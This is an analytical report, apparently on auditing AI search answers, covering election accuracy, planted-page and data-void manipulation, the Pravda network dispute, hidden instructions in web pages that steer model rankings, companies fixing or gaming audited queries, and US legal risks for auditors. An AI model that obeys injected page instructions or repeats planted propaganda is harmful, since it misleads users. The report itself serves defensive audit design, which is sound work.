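Audits of the 2026 US midterms mostly tested whether answers were accurate and where they came from. Gardner (2026) describes the largest audit in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The audit covered 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven AI products, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, and found substantial gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions. Language is a useful test of bias here because the voter registration deadline is the same in both languages.

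Official websites are another baseline that both parties can accept. States United's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 answers about voting in six states. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its answers, and Google did in 55.6%. Around February 2, 2026, partway through the study, Google began replacing some written summaries with lists of links, apparently more often for election searches. This reduced the risk of a wrong answer, but the lists didn't consistently direct voters to official sites.

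Withholding an answer can look political even if nobody intended it. In late October 2026, Google's AI Mode declined to tell users in the US who had won the 2020 presidential election. According to *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026), the Gemini app correctly named Joe Biden, and AI Mode itself gave direct answers to journalists who connected through other countries. Location therefore affected the answer. Google called the refusal a technical gap, but outsiders cannot check that explanation.

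Some audits also examined the sources behind election answers. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that AI models mostly cited government sites in response to neutral questions and news media in response to adversarial ones. The mix of sources was not clearly related to accuracy. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced the sources five models used for the Senate races and found that Grok favoured The New York Times while Claude relied on Wikipedia. Neither result shows which candidates the answers favoured. That deserves testing, because chatbots were recommending candidates before the midterms, as McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*.

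Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, tried to measure political slant directly. Before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, they put about 4,360 election searches to four search engines and two language models. In Europe, the search engines mentioned far-right parties and politicians more than polls, past results or media coverage would predict. In the US, Google favoured topics that mattered more to Republican voters, while other search engines favoured those that mattered more to Democratic voters.

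Using three baselines makes the European result more convincing, since a party that is rising in the polls may deserve more attention than its last election result suggests. But the study counted mentions, and a page that mentions a far-right party may be attacking it. To find out whom an AI answer favours, auditors could ask identical questions about both candidates in a race, remove the names from the answers, and have supporters of each party rate how favourable each answer is. Two equally flattering answers would still be biased, though, if only one candidate had a fraud conviction.

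## How easily can outsiders manipulate the answers, and how can this be measured?

AI search products write their answers from web pages, and anyone can publish a web page. Marketers, fraudsters and governments therefore have a reason to publish pages they hope a language model will repeat. Auditors can measure this by counting how often answers cite existing suspect pages. They can also plant a harmless false claim and check whether answers repeat it.

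### How people get their claims into answers

The easiest targets are data voids, search topics with few reliable pages. Thomas Germain filled one with his ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data on search interest in the subject is a flat line, so he had no competition but almost no audience.

On busier subjects, website owners write or rewrite pages so that AI answers will cite or favour them, a practice the industry calls generative engine optimisation. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found 13 companies that advertised such services, with entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Much of this optimisation is ordinary marketing. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes companies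 that publish a list of the best products in their field and put themselves first. He mentions an unnamed study in which ChatGPT cited such a list in about 44% of searches for the best of something.

Some of the marketing is close to fraud. Gizmodo lists several of Germain's examples, including an AI answer that repeated a cannabis company's false claim that its gummies were "free from side effects". Answers about companies that sell gold for retirement accounts drew on the companies' own press releases, and a fraudulent investment firm could issue press releases too.

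A page can also contain hidden instructions meant for the language model rather than human readers, such as an order to rank a competitor lower. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments in which this worked. Most used small sets of products, in one case ten fictitious coffee machines, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed against a live search engine.

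Someone with enough money can publish the same claims in bulk across many websites so that some copies reach search results or the training data of future models. States are the best-known users of this method.

### Counting machine-written sources

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often AI answers cite machine-written pages. They asked 712 questions about politics, health and the environment on the websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers extracted the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 3,056 of these, or 16%. The flagged share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

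The detector had made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 that the researchers had language models write. It did much worse on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishers of machine-written text, and missed 31.4% of them. Nobody has confirmed that a machine wrote all 105. If one did, and if the detector misses cited pages at the same rate and raises no false alarms, the real share is about 23%:

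0.16 ÷ (1 − 0.314) ≈ 0.23

The corrected share could be higher still. In the test, Allaham and Diakopoulos counted most articles labeled "mixed" as machine-written, but in the audit they left out pages that the detector labeled "possibly AI". If they had counted none of the mixed articles as machine-written, the detector would have missed 45% of the machine-written articles in the test, and the corrected share would be 29%.

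None of these figures measures manipulation, because machine-written pages can be accurate and people can write propaganda themselves. Some of the flagged pages were on a US government archive of medical papers, where authors may have used a language model to improve their English. The figures do suggest that blocking the worst websites would achieve little, because the flagged pages were spread across 1,754 websites, two-thirds of which had only one.

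### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people read them, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group called this "LLM grooming".

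A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. It had tested them on 15 false stories that Pravda sites had spread.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute the figure and the explanation. They object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its grading rules, that it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that it counted answers that mentioned a claim in order to warn against it.

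One audit tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok with 13 prompts on April 22, 2025. It ran each prompt four times on each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, but only four of these used the link to support the false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives readers little warning about the source.

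The number of links to Pravda varied with the type of prompt. Three of the 13 prompts were about well-known false claims that reputable media had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to Pravda. Five prompts came from NewsGuard and produced 14 links in 160 answers. The remaining five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia, and produced 20 links in 160 answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* concludes that chatbots cite Pravda when they find little else, and that deliberate grooming is not needed to explain these citations.

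The test is good evidence that people who ask ordinary questions about Russia's war will rarely see these sites. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since three prompts are very few to represent all well-covered subjects. The two explanations are also compatible, because someone who publishes 3.6 million articles will fill many data voids, possibly on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create voids artificially.

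A later ISD study also found that data voids, where reliable coverage is scarce, help propaganda get into chatbots' answers, according to Riddle. But the chatbots linked to pro-Kremlin sources far more often when asked about NATO or peace talks than about Ukrainian refugees. Reliable coverage of NATO is plentiful, so data voids can't be the whole explanation unless the questions were about very specific claims.

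Part of the disagreement is about whether the false claims come from a model's training data or from pages it finds when it searches. An auditor could test this by asking the same questions with web search turned off. The source affects how long the problem lasts, because a search engine can drop a website immediately, while a company can't easily remove its content from a trained model. However, according to a University of Technology Sydney comment (UTS, 2025), "groomed" behaviour may not survive model updates.

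Counting links to known propaganda sites also misses claims that reach chatbots through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda links among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes X users attach to posts. If a chatbot repeats a Pravda story and cites Wikipedia for it, the answer won't be counted. Lawfare describes a similar problem with Storm-1516, a Russian operation whose stories pass through so many outlets that they eventually reach ordinary search results.

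### Planting a false claim

An auditor who plants a claim knows where and when it originated. Planting one can take little work. Germain spent about 20 minutes on his hot-dog article, and it fooled Google Search, the Gemini app and ChatGPT, but not Anthropic's Claude. He had the same success with an article about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take Germain's title with an article falsely claiming she had won a later contest, but the AI kept naming Germain. By then, several other pages had repeated his story, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false, so a second lie no longer had a data void to fill. Germain thinks these pages were the main reason her attempt failed.

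Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test in April 2026 on ten live AI search services, four used mainly in English and six in Chinese. They first recorded which websites the services cited most, then chose nine that let ordinary users post. They published three articles on each website, one about an invented concept, one about an invented product and one that took a side in an existing debate about technology. Every article contained markers, which are phrases, names or numbers that nobody else would use.

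Eight of the ten services cited an article about the invented concept within a week, the fastest within a day. Across all three subjects, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a marker. Because these rates differ, an auditor should check an answer's text as well as its links. After Google first cited an article about the invented concept, 45.5% of its answers to questions about the concept cited one, but only 6.1% contained a marker.

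The researchers repeated the test on ten more invented subjects, with three posts for each. Nine subjects produced at least one citation or marker, and on average about five of the ten services cited the posts.

They also made up a scientific technique and paid $14 to have it promoted by a company that sells visibility in AI answers. Within 28 minutes, the company had published 13 posts about it. An hour later, Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, cited one of the posts and repeated its markers. This single purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often it does.

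### What a planted-page test needs

The subject should be invented, so that other people's pages can't explain the result. Liu and colleagues first asked all ten services about each invented subject and used it only if none returned anything substantive (their threshold was fewer than 5% of services). They applied the same test to the markers for the existing debate.

The auditor also needs to ask the same questions about a similar claim that nobody has planted, to measure how often a model makes up such answers without a source. An AI Overview did this when Common Sense Media asked about an invented Supreme Court ruling. When Gizmodo asked ChatGPT for the best hot-dog eater among tech reporters, the chatbot offered a hypothetical ranking with Kara Swisher first. If an auditor had planted a page about Swisher, this answer would have looked like a successful manipulation. Markers, such as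 an odd number in the planted page, reduce the problem because a model is unlikely to invent the same number by chance.

Auditors need to run each search many times. Gizmodo reported that the AI Overview no longer named Germain, but The Donut (2026), a newsletter, reported on February 24 that the trick had still worked the night before. Google may have changed the answer between the two checks, the testers may have worded their searches differently, or the answer may vary from one search to the next. One search each isn't enough to tell which. New accounts don't guarantee independent results. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that AI search agents share the pages they fetch across accounts, so a test from one account may affect the results another gets.

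Publicity can also ruin the test. In 2024, journalists wrote about Google's AI advising people to put glue on pizza. Fortune (2024) reported that the AI Overview was soon giving the same advice and citing a Business Insider article about the incident. Auditors should therefore not announce a test until they have finished all their searches.

Afterwards, the auditor should delete the pages and keep searching. Liu and colleagues deleted theirs after 11 days and kept searching for four more. Citations fell, but Doubao and several other services still cited the deleted articles during those four days. Four days is too short to show how long a deleted claim can persist in the answers.

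### Is it right to plant falsehoods?

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes. They uploaded two fake studies of it. Within weeks, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real, and peer-reviewed papers later cited the fake studies, according to Futurism. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the information that spread as obviously wrong.

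The experiment exposed a weakness, but someone with sore eyes could have read about bixonimania instead of finding out what was wrong. The team has since taken the studies down, but this does not correct the papers that cite them.

Liu and colleagues took more precautions. They avoided health, finance, politics, public safety and anything aimed at vulnerable people, and they impersonated nobody. They gave themselves four weeks to delete the posts they controlled, then searched again to see whether any of the material was still in the answers. They also reported their findings to all ten services. The posts they had bought were on accounts that belonged to the seller, so they could only ask for their removal, which is a good reason to keep such purchases rare.

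Because of these precautions, the published success rates come from subjects that hardly matter, since auditors shouldn't plant anything false on the subjects where manipulation would do the most damage.

### Does optimisation work?

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term "generative engine optimisation" in a 2024 paper. They rewrote web pages, for example by adding statistics or quotations or making the tone more authoritative, and tested the rewrites on about 1,000 questions with five web pages each. They mainly measured how much of a model's answer was devoted to the rewritten page, and the results looked promising.

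Puerto and colleagues tested the same methods and two new ones on more than 1,900 searches and 16,000 documents, covering shopping, video games, books, general questions, news and debates. They measured how early in the answer the model cited a page. Of 54 combinations of method and subject, only three showed a statistically significant improvement, all of them for shopping or video games. The largest improvement moved a page up by an average of 0.36 places, whereas putting a shopping page first in the list that the model received moved it up by 2.77. Adding statistics to pages about debates moved them down by an average of 0.8 places. No method worked on a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

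The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to, because a page can take up more of an answer without the model citing it earlier. Puerto and colleagues point out that when the 2024 paper adjusted its word counts for position, the scores generally fell. They also found that the gains shrank as more pages used the same method, since one page can only move up if another moves down.

Their experiment used small models that are now old, and it gave each model a fixed list of documents. On the live web, a page first has to get onto that list. The tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that this is where most of the advantage lies. They wrote pairs of matching articles about five obscure places and put one on a website that AI services often cited and the other on a website that they rarely or never cited. The first article appeared in answers sooner in all five pairs. In the best case, it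 took 20 posts on the less-cited website before any service picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week. (Germain's personal website needed one post, so some self-hosted pages do much better than others.)

Publishing more articles on the same website also increased citations, though with diminishing returns. One article received 24 citations and a set of 20 received 128. Each quantity had a different invented subject, so the subjects may account for some of that difference.

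But all the articles in these live tests followed the same optimised template, so the study can't show whether the template helped. A simple test would be to publish plain and optimised versions of articles about matched subjects on the same website on the same day.

### A usable measure of success

"Can people manipulate AI answers?" is not a useful question for an audit, because the answer is obviously yes. A more useful measure is the success rate for a given effort on a given class of searches:

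success rate = share of answers that repeat the planted claim − share that repeat a matched unplanted claim

The auditor should report it along with the number of pages planted, the kind of website, the class of searches and the length of the test. Rates for different classes can then be compared, provided that the effort was the same. In the main test by Liu and colleagues, it was nine articles per subject. They published citation rates that start on the day a service first cited an article, which leaves out the failures before that day and all the services that never cited one. The other two columns below are rough estimates for all answers in the first week, on the assumption that the 1,004 answers were spread evenly over the three subjects:

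| Subject | Cited an article, from first citation on | Cited an article, all answers | Repeated a marker, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 39% | 20% |
| Invented product | 36.4% | 9% | 1% |
| Existing debate | 18.8% | 5% | 1% |

The planted articles on the existing debate had to compete with everything already written about it, and their claims almost never reached the text of an answer. One success on an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence about common ones. Germain's article was probably the only page on its subject, whereas a false page about aspirin would compete with thousands of accurate ones.

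But each row of the table covers only one subject, so the differences between rows could partly reflect which three subjects Liu and colleagues chose. Their follow-up collected 2,100 answers, but answers about the same subject tend to be alike, so it is less precise than a study of 2,100 independent answers would be. Nine successes in ten subjects are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 60% to 98%. An auditor comparing classes of searches should plant claims on a few dozen subjects in each class.

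A low success rate on a common question can matter more than a high one on an obscure question. If a planted claim gets into 20% of answers to a question that people ask 50 times a month, ten answers a month will repeat it. If it gets into 0.1% of answers to a question that people ask a million times a month, 1,000 will. Such a low rate is also hard to detect. Even if none of 1,000 independent answers contained the claim, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 bad answers a month.

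Auditors could plant true statements to test common and sensitive subjects without deceiving anyone. A doctor could publish an accurate page about aspirin that contains an unusual but harmless comparison, and researchers could check whether AI answers repeat it. This would measure how easily a new page can influence an answer about medicine, but not whether the search engine would have rejected a false page.

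## Can a company change its answers because it is being tested?

An AI answer that an auditor graded in March may be different in April. The company may have installed a new model, which changes the answers for everyone. It may have fixed the particular answers that the auditor complained about. Or it may have recognised the auditor's searches and given them better answers than it gives the public.

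If the company releases a new model, the audit goes out of date, but its results were right when the auditor collected them. If the company fixes its answers to the audited searches, only users who type those searches benefit, so anyone who repeats the audit with the same list will overestimate the improvement. The problem is most serious if the company gives testers different answers from other users, because then the results never described what users saw, however large the sample was.

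Google could tell many testers apart from the public. It already shows CAPTCHAs to visitors it suspects are programs, and most crawlers search without logging in. None of the audits described above reports that Google gives testers more accurate AI answers, but they were not designed to test for this.

### The Guardian's health searches

In early January 2026, The Guardian published an investigation of health advice in Google's AI Overviews. The newspaper ran a range of searches and showed the answers to charities, medical experts and patient groups, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. One answer advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said it could jeopardise a patient's chances of being well enough for treatment. Another answer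 listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The charity Mind called some answers about psychosis and eating disorders "very dangerous advice".

When asked for the normal range for liver blood tests, Google gave many numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust added that the answers included no warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. Someone with the disease might therefore skip a follow-up appointment.

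Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that most AI Overviews are factual and helpful. It later said its own clinicians had found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate". Google and the charities could both be right about the liver answers, since a correct range can still mislead a patient it doesn't apply to. The newspaper chose which searches to run, so its examples don't show how often health answers are wrong.

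On January 11, The Guardian reported that Google had removed the AI Overviews for searches about the normal ranges for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed two days later that both searches showed only excerpts from ordinary results. But according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, AI Overviews still appeared for "lft reference range" (LFT means liver function test) and "lft test reference range". Google said it was reviewing these too. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that the removal covered specific phrases, not health searches as a whole.

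Google told The Independent that it doesn't comment on individual removals, so outsiders can't confirm why the answers disappeared. An AI Overview can also appear at one moment and not the next. But two news outlets checked on different days, soon after the first report, so the most likely explanation is that Google fixed the problem.

Hebditch welcomed the removal but warned that differently worded questions could still produce misleading answers. In November 2026 her charity, now called Liver UK, joined others in asking the British government for safety standards and for monitoring of how AI health information affects patients (Liver UK, 2026). Testers' copies may be the only public record of an answer that Google has removed. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health advice harms someone, no record of it exists outside the platform.

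### How repairs distort a score

Suppose an auditor publishes 1,000 searches, 90 of which produced wrong answers, and that these searches account for 0.01% of all the AI answers people see. The company then fixes all 90. Anyone who repeats the test will find an error rate of zero. If the rate for all other searches is still 9%, the rate for the whole population has hardly moved:

9% × (1 − 0.0001) = 8.9991%

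Google may also remove an answer instead of correcting it, as it did with the liver tests. The search then no longer counts toward the error rate, because there is no answer to grade. Auditors who repeat a test should therefore report how many AI answers disappeared as well as how many improved.

Some failures go away without repair because answers vary from one run to the next. An auditor could separate repair from chance by publishing a random half of the failures. Suppose there are 200 failures and the auditor publishes 100. On the next run, 10 of the published searches still fail, compared with 60 of the unpublished ones. Chance and general improvements removed about 40 failures from each half, so publication probably accounts for the other 50 in the published half. The auditor should immediately report any answer that could injure someone and leave it out of the experiment.

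### Two precedents from Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, carried out a large-scale cleanup of the search results that regulators were checking, according to a Reuters investigation based on its internal documents (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). In 2024, Japanese regulators were looking for scams by searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. By the last four days of the campaign, they were finding none. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the advertiser checks that Meta had feared. Meta later used the tactic in other countries.

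A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, said there was nothing misleading about this, because the company had removed the ads from its platforms as well as the library. The deletions protected some users, but the documents describe an effort to manage the "prevalence perception" of scams and to make problem ads "not findable" for regulators and journalists. Once Meta had removed scam ads from the results of regulators' searches, those results no longer indicated how common scams were elsewhere on its platforms. On December 3, 2026, the EU's top regulator told Meta to overhaul its handling of scam ads or risk a fine, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

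A company can also distort a study without meaning to. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, academics working with Meta gave randomly chosen Facebook users a chronological feed and compared it with the normal algorithmic feed. In the results, published in Science in 2023, the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources, which seemed to show that Facebook's algorithm protected people from misinformation.

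Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm during the experiment. Meta was trying to limit false claims of voter fraud around the presidential election. In a separate dataset from Meta, they found untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

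A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The algorithmic feed had 59.1% as much untrustworthy content as the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut that amount by 24%, the figure without them would have been:

59.1% ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78%

The normal algorithm's advantage would then be about 22%, roughly half of what the experiment found. This assumes that the changes caused the whole decline, applied throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy content differently than the original study did, and they acknowledge that the dates don't match exactly.

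Outsiders can't do the calculation properly because Meta has not published the details. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 changes from a leaked congressional memo. On November 30, in the middle of the experiment, Meta stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud, and it started again after the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The study's researchers stand by their results, and had warned that a different ranking system might have produced different ones.

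None of this suggests that Meta made the changes to influence the experiment. But the researchers had registered their design in advance, while Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this gap to improve its image if it knew someone was studying it.

### What can an auditor conclude if the owner may cheat?

Computer scientists have studied this problem mainly for systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as approving a loan. The auditor typically sends in a list of applicants and compares the approval rates of two groups.

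In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a model owner who answers honestly during the audit and changes the model afterwards. The new model has to give the same answers to the queries the auditor already sent, but its other answers can change. Suppose only 2,000 searches exist, and an auditor tests a random 1,000 and finds 9% of the answers wrong. That is a good estimate for all 2,000 on the day of the test. But the company can later change the other 1,000 answers, so the overall error rate could end up anywhere from 4.5% to 54.5%.

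Auditors can limit such manipulation if they know what kind of rule the system follows. If a lender approves everyone above some income, an auditor who finds the cut-off knows how the lender treats every applicant. Language models don't follow such simple rules. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that when a model can fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing queries works better than random sampling, because the answer to one query reveals nothing about the answers to others. The proof covers yes-or-no decisions, but it suggests that auditors of AI answers would also gain little from carefully choosing a short list of searches. An auditor who suspects that a company has changed its answers has to test a new random sample.

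*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers a system owner who gives the auditor different answers from those it gives users. It assumes the worst case, in which the owner recognises every test query and sees them all before replying. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair and whether an honest system could plausibly have given them. An owner who knows what the auditor considers plausible can always pass by choosing answers that are both plausible and fair. Such answers must exist, because otherwise the auditor would know without testing that the system was unfair.

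Cheating is harder when the auditor has information the company doesn't. Suppose the auditor has a secret set of loan applicants and knows which of them repaid their loans. A lender that only pretends to be fair has to change some of its decisions for the audit, and some of the changed decisions will be wrong. If the auditor finds more mistakes than an honest lender would make, the lender is probably cheating.

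Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this approach on photographs of celebrities and US census records. Owners could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. As the number of queries rose to 5,000, the gap they could hide shrank to zero on an easy task, judging whether a person was smiling. In the other cases, they could still hide some of the gap, because honest systems also make many mistakes on harder tasks, so the extra mistakes from cheating don't stand out.

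The owner may also adapt during the audit. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) models an owner who starts altering answers based on the auditor's running estimate. The paper's method still gives a reliable result if the chance of altering any one comparison stays below one half, but an outsider would have trouble checking that condition.

Auditing accuracy requires a different kind of private knowledge. A secret answer key would not expose a company that cheated on such an audit, because the company would be giving the auditor unusually good answers. The auditor could detect the cheating by comparing those answers with a record of what real users saw for the same searches. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call access to a company's unmanipulated answers "ideal, yet unrealistic", but for search engines, volunteers with browser extensions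 can provide some of them.

### A design for repeated audits

An auditor who wants to detect all of these changes needs more than one set of searches. A fixed panel, a list that the auditor reruns every round, is best for measuring trends because differences between samples can't change the score. A fresh random sample, which the auditor keeps secret until the test is over, is best for estimating the current error rate. Both lists should come from the same source.

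Suppose 9% of answers are wrong at first, both on a fixed panel of searches and in a fresh sample. A year later, the error rate is 5% on the panel and 8% in a new sample. With 1,000 answers in each, chance alone would rarely produce a three-point gap, so the company has probably fixed its answers to searches on the panel.

Before publishing a failed query, the auditor should also write several paraphrases of it and keep them secret. For the liver question, these would include abbreviations such as "lft reference range", since patients may copy the term from a test report. If answers improve for the published wording but not for the paraphrases, the repair covered only the published wording.

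The auditor should compare crawled answers with answers donated by users for the same searches at about the same time. Because the wording of AI Overviews almost never repeats, the comparison should be between error rates, and graders should not know where each answer came from. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 6% error rate for the crawler and 9% for users, the auditor would need about 1,200 answers from each.

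A gap between the volunteers' answers and the crawler's would not prove cheating, because Google may personalise answers for logged-in users. The auditor can test for this with the clean-browser controls described earlier. If the answers in the volunteers' clean browsers resemble what the volunteers saw, but the crawler's answers do not, personalisation is not the explanation. The auditor would still have to rule out differences in location.

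| Change | Fixed panel | Fresh secret sample | Paraphrases of published failures | Crawled and donated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate model | Improves | Improves | Improve | Similar |
| Narrow repair of reported searches | Improves | Hardly changes | Hardly change | Similar |
| Better answers for testers only | Improves | Improves | Improve | Donated answers are worse |

### Should auditors publish their searches?

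Publishing the searches lets other people check the grading and repeat the test. Critics of NewsGuard's chatbot test complained that they couldn't do this because NewsGuard had not released all its prompts. But the company being tested can study a public list too. Google's researchers have gone through SimpleQA and corrected its answers, so the company knows that benchmark very well. This isn't evidence that Google tuned AI Overviews to SimpleQA, but repeating the same questions could not rule that out.

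Secrecy also has limits, because Google receives every search an auditor runs. If the same machines send the same secret list every week, Google could find the pattern in its logs. Auditors should use each secret sample only once. They should also send the searches one at a time, since Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that the owner of an audited system can cheat more easily if it has all the queries before answering any.

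A good compromise is to publish the list of searches and the saved answers only after the test. Beforehand, the auditor would release a hash of the list, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. Anyone could later recompute the hash from the published list and confirm that the auditor had not dropped any searches. If the searches came from volunteers' histories, an independent reviewer could check them privately instead. The auditor can no longer use a published list to estimate the overall error rate, but can run it again alongside the next secret sample to measure how much the company has fixed.

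## What legal risks do outside auditors run?

When auditors publish a study, they also reveal to the company how they collected the answers, often with a program posing as a human user. In the United States, the company can sue them for computer intrusion, breach of its terms of service, or breaking digital locks in violation of copyright law. Potential damages range from a few hundred dollars to more than a university could pay.

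### Computer-intrusion law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Companies can also sue under it if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The Act has no provision on whether breaking a website's rules makes a visit unauthorised, which is why Sandvig and colleagues worried about automated audits in 2014.

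Two years later, Christian Sandvig, three other researchers and a journalism group challenged the law in court. Two of the researchers, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to post fictitious jobs and job seekers on hiring websites to test whether race or gender affected a candidate's rank, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Sandvig v. Barr*. They would label the posts as fake so that no real person wasted time on them, but the websites' terms prohibited false information. The government argued that the researchers faced no credible threat of prosecution, though a senior Justice Department official testified that such a prosecution was not "impossible".

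In March 2020 the court held that merely breaking the terms of a consumer website is not a crime under the CFAA. The planned research was therefore legal under that law, and the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research. ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) points out that the ruling doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia, and DisputeSoft notes that website owners can still bring civil suits.

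The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law concerns which parts of a computer a person may enter, not their reasons for entering. The court did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier.

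In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the CFAA probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can view without a password. hiQ had scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit, and LinkedIn had told it to stop and tried to block it.

A crawler that reads Google's results while logged out is fairly safe from claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. Auditing products that require an account is riskier. In 2016 the same court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept accessing Facebook accounts with the users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. An auditor who opens new ChatGPT accounts after OpenAI has closed the old ones and sent a warning letter could face a similar claim.

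### Terms of service

LinkedIn eventually won the *hiQ* case, which is often remembered as a victory for scraping. In November 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by paying people who used fake profiles. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and agreed to stop.

To win a contract case, a company has to show that the auditor agreed to its terms, broke them and caused a loss. Google's terms prohibit automated scraping, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sued SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results*. Agreement is easy to prove if the auditor clicked "accept" when opening an account, but harder if the auditor's crawler never logged in. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit the company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. The ruling depended on the wording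 of Meta's terms, so a court could reach a different conclusion about Google's.

An audit also causes very little loss. Google charges $5 per 1,000 searches for one of its search interfaces, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). At that price, the 55,393 searches by Xu and colleagues would have cost $277. This is a rough guide, because that interface doesn't supply AI Overviews. Losing an account may hurt a researcher more than paying damages would, particularly if it contains years of email.

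Companies can try to increase what an auditor might owe by setting damages in advance in their terms of service. Since November 2024, X's terms have demanded $15,000 per million posts from anyone who views or collects more than a million in a day. US courts generally refuse to enforce such a sum if it is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss, but a researcher may have to go to court to find out whether it is enforceable.

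### Google's case against SerpApi

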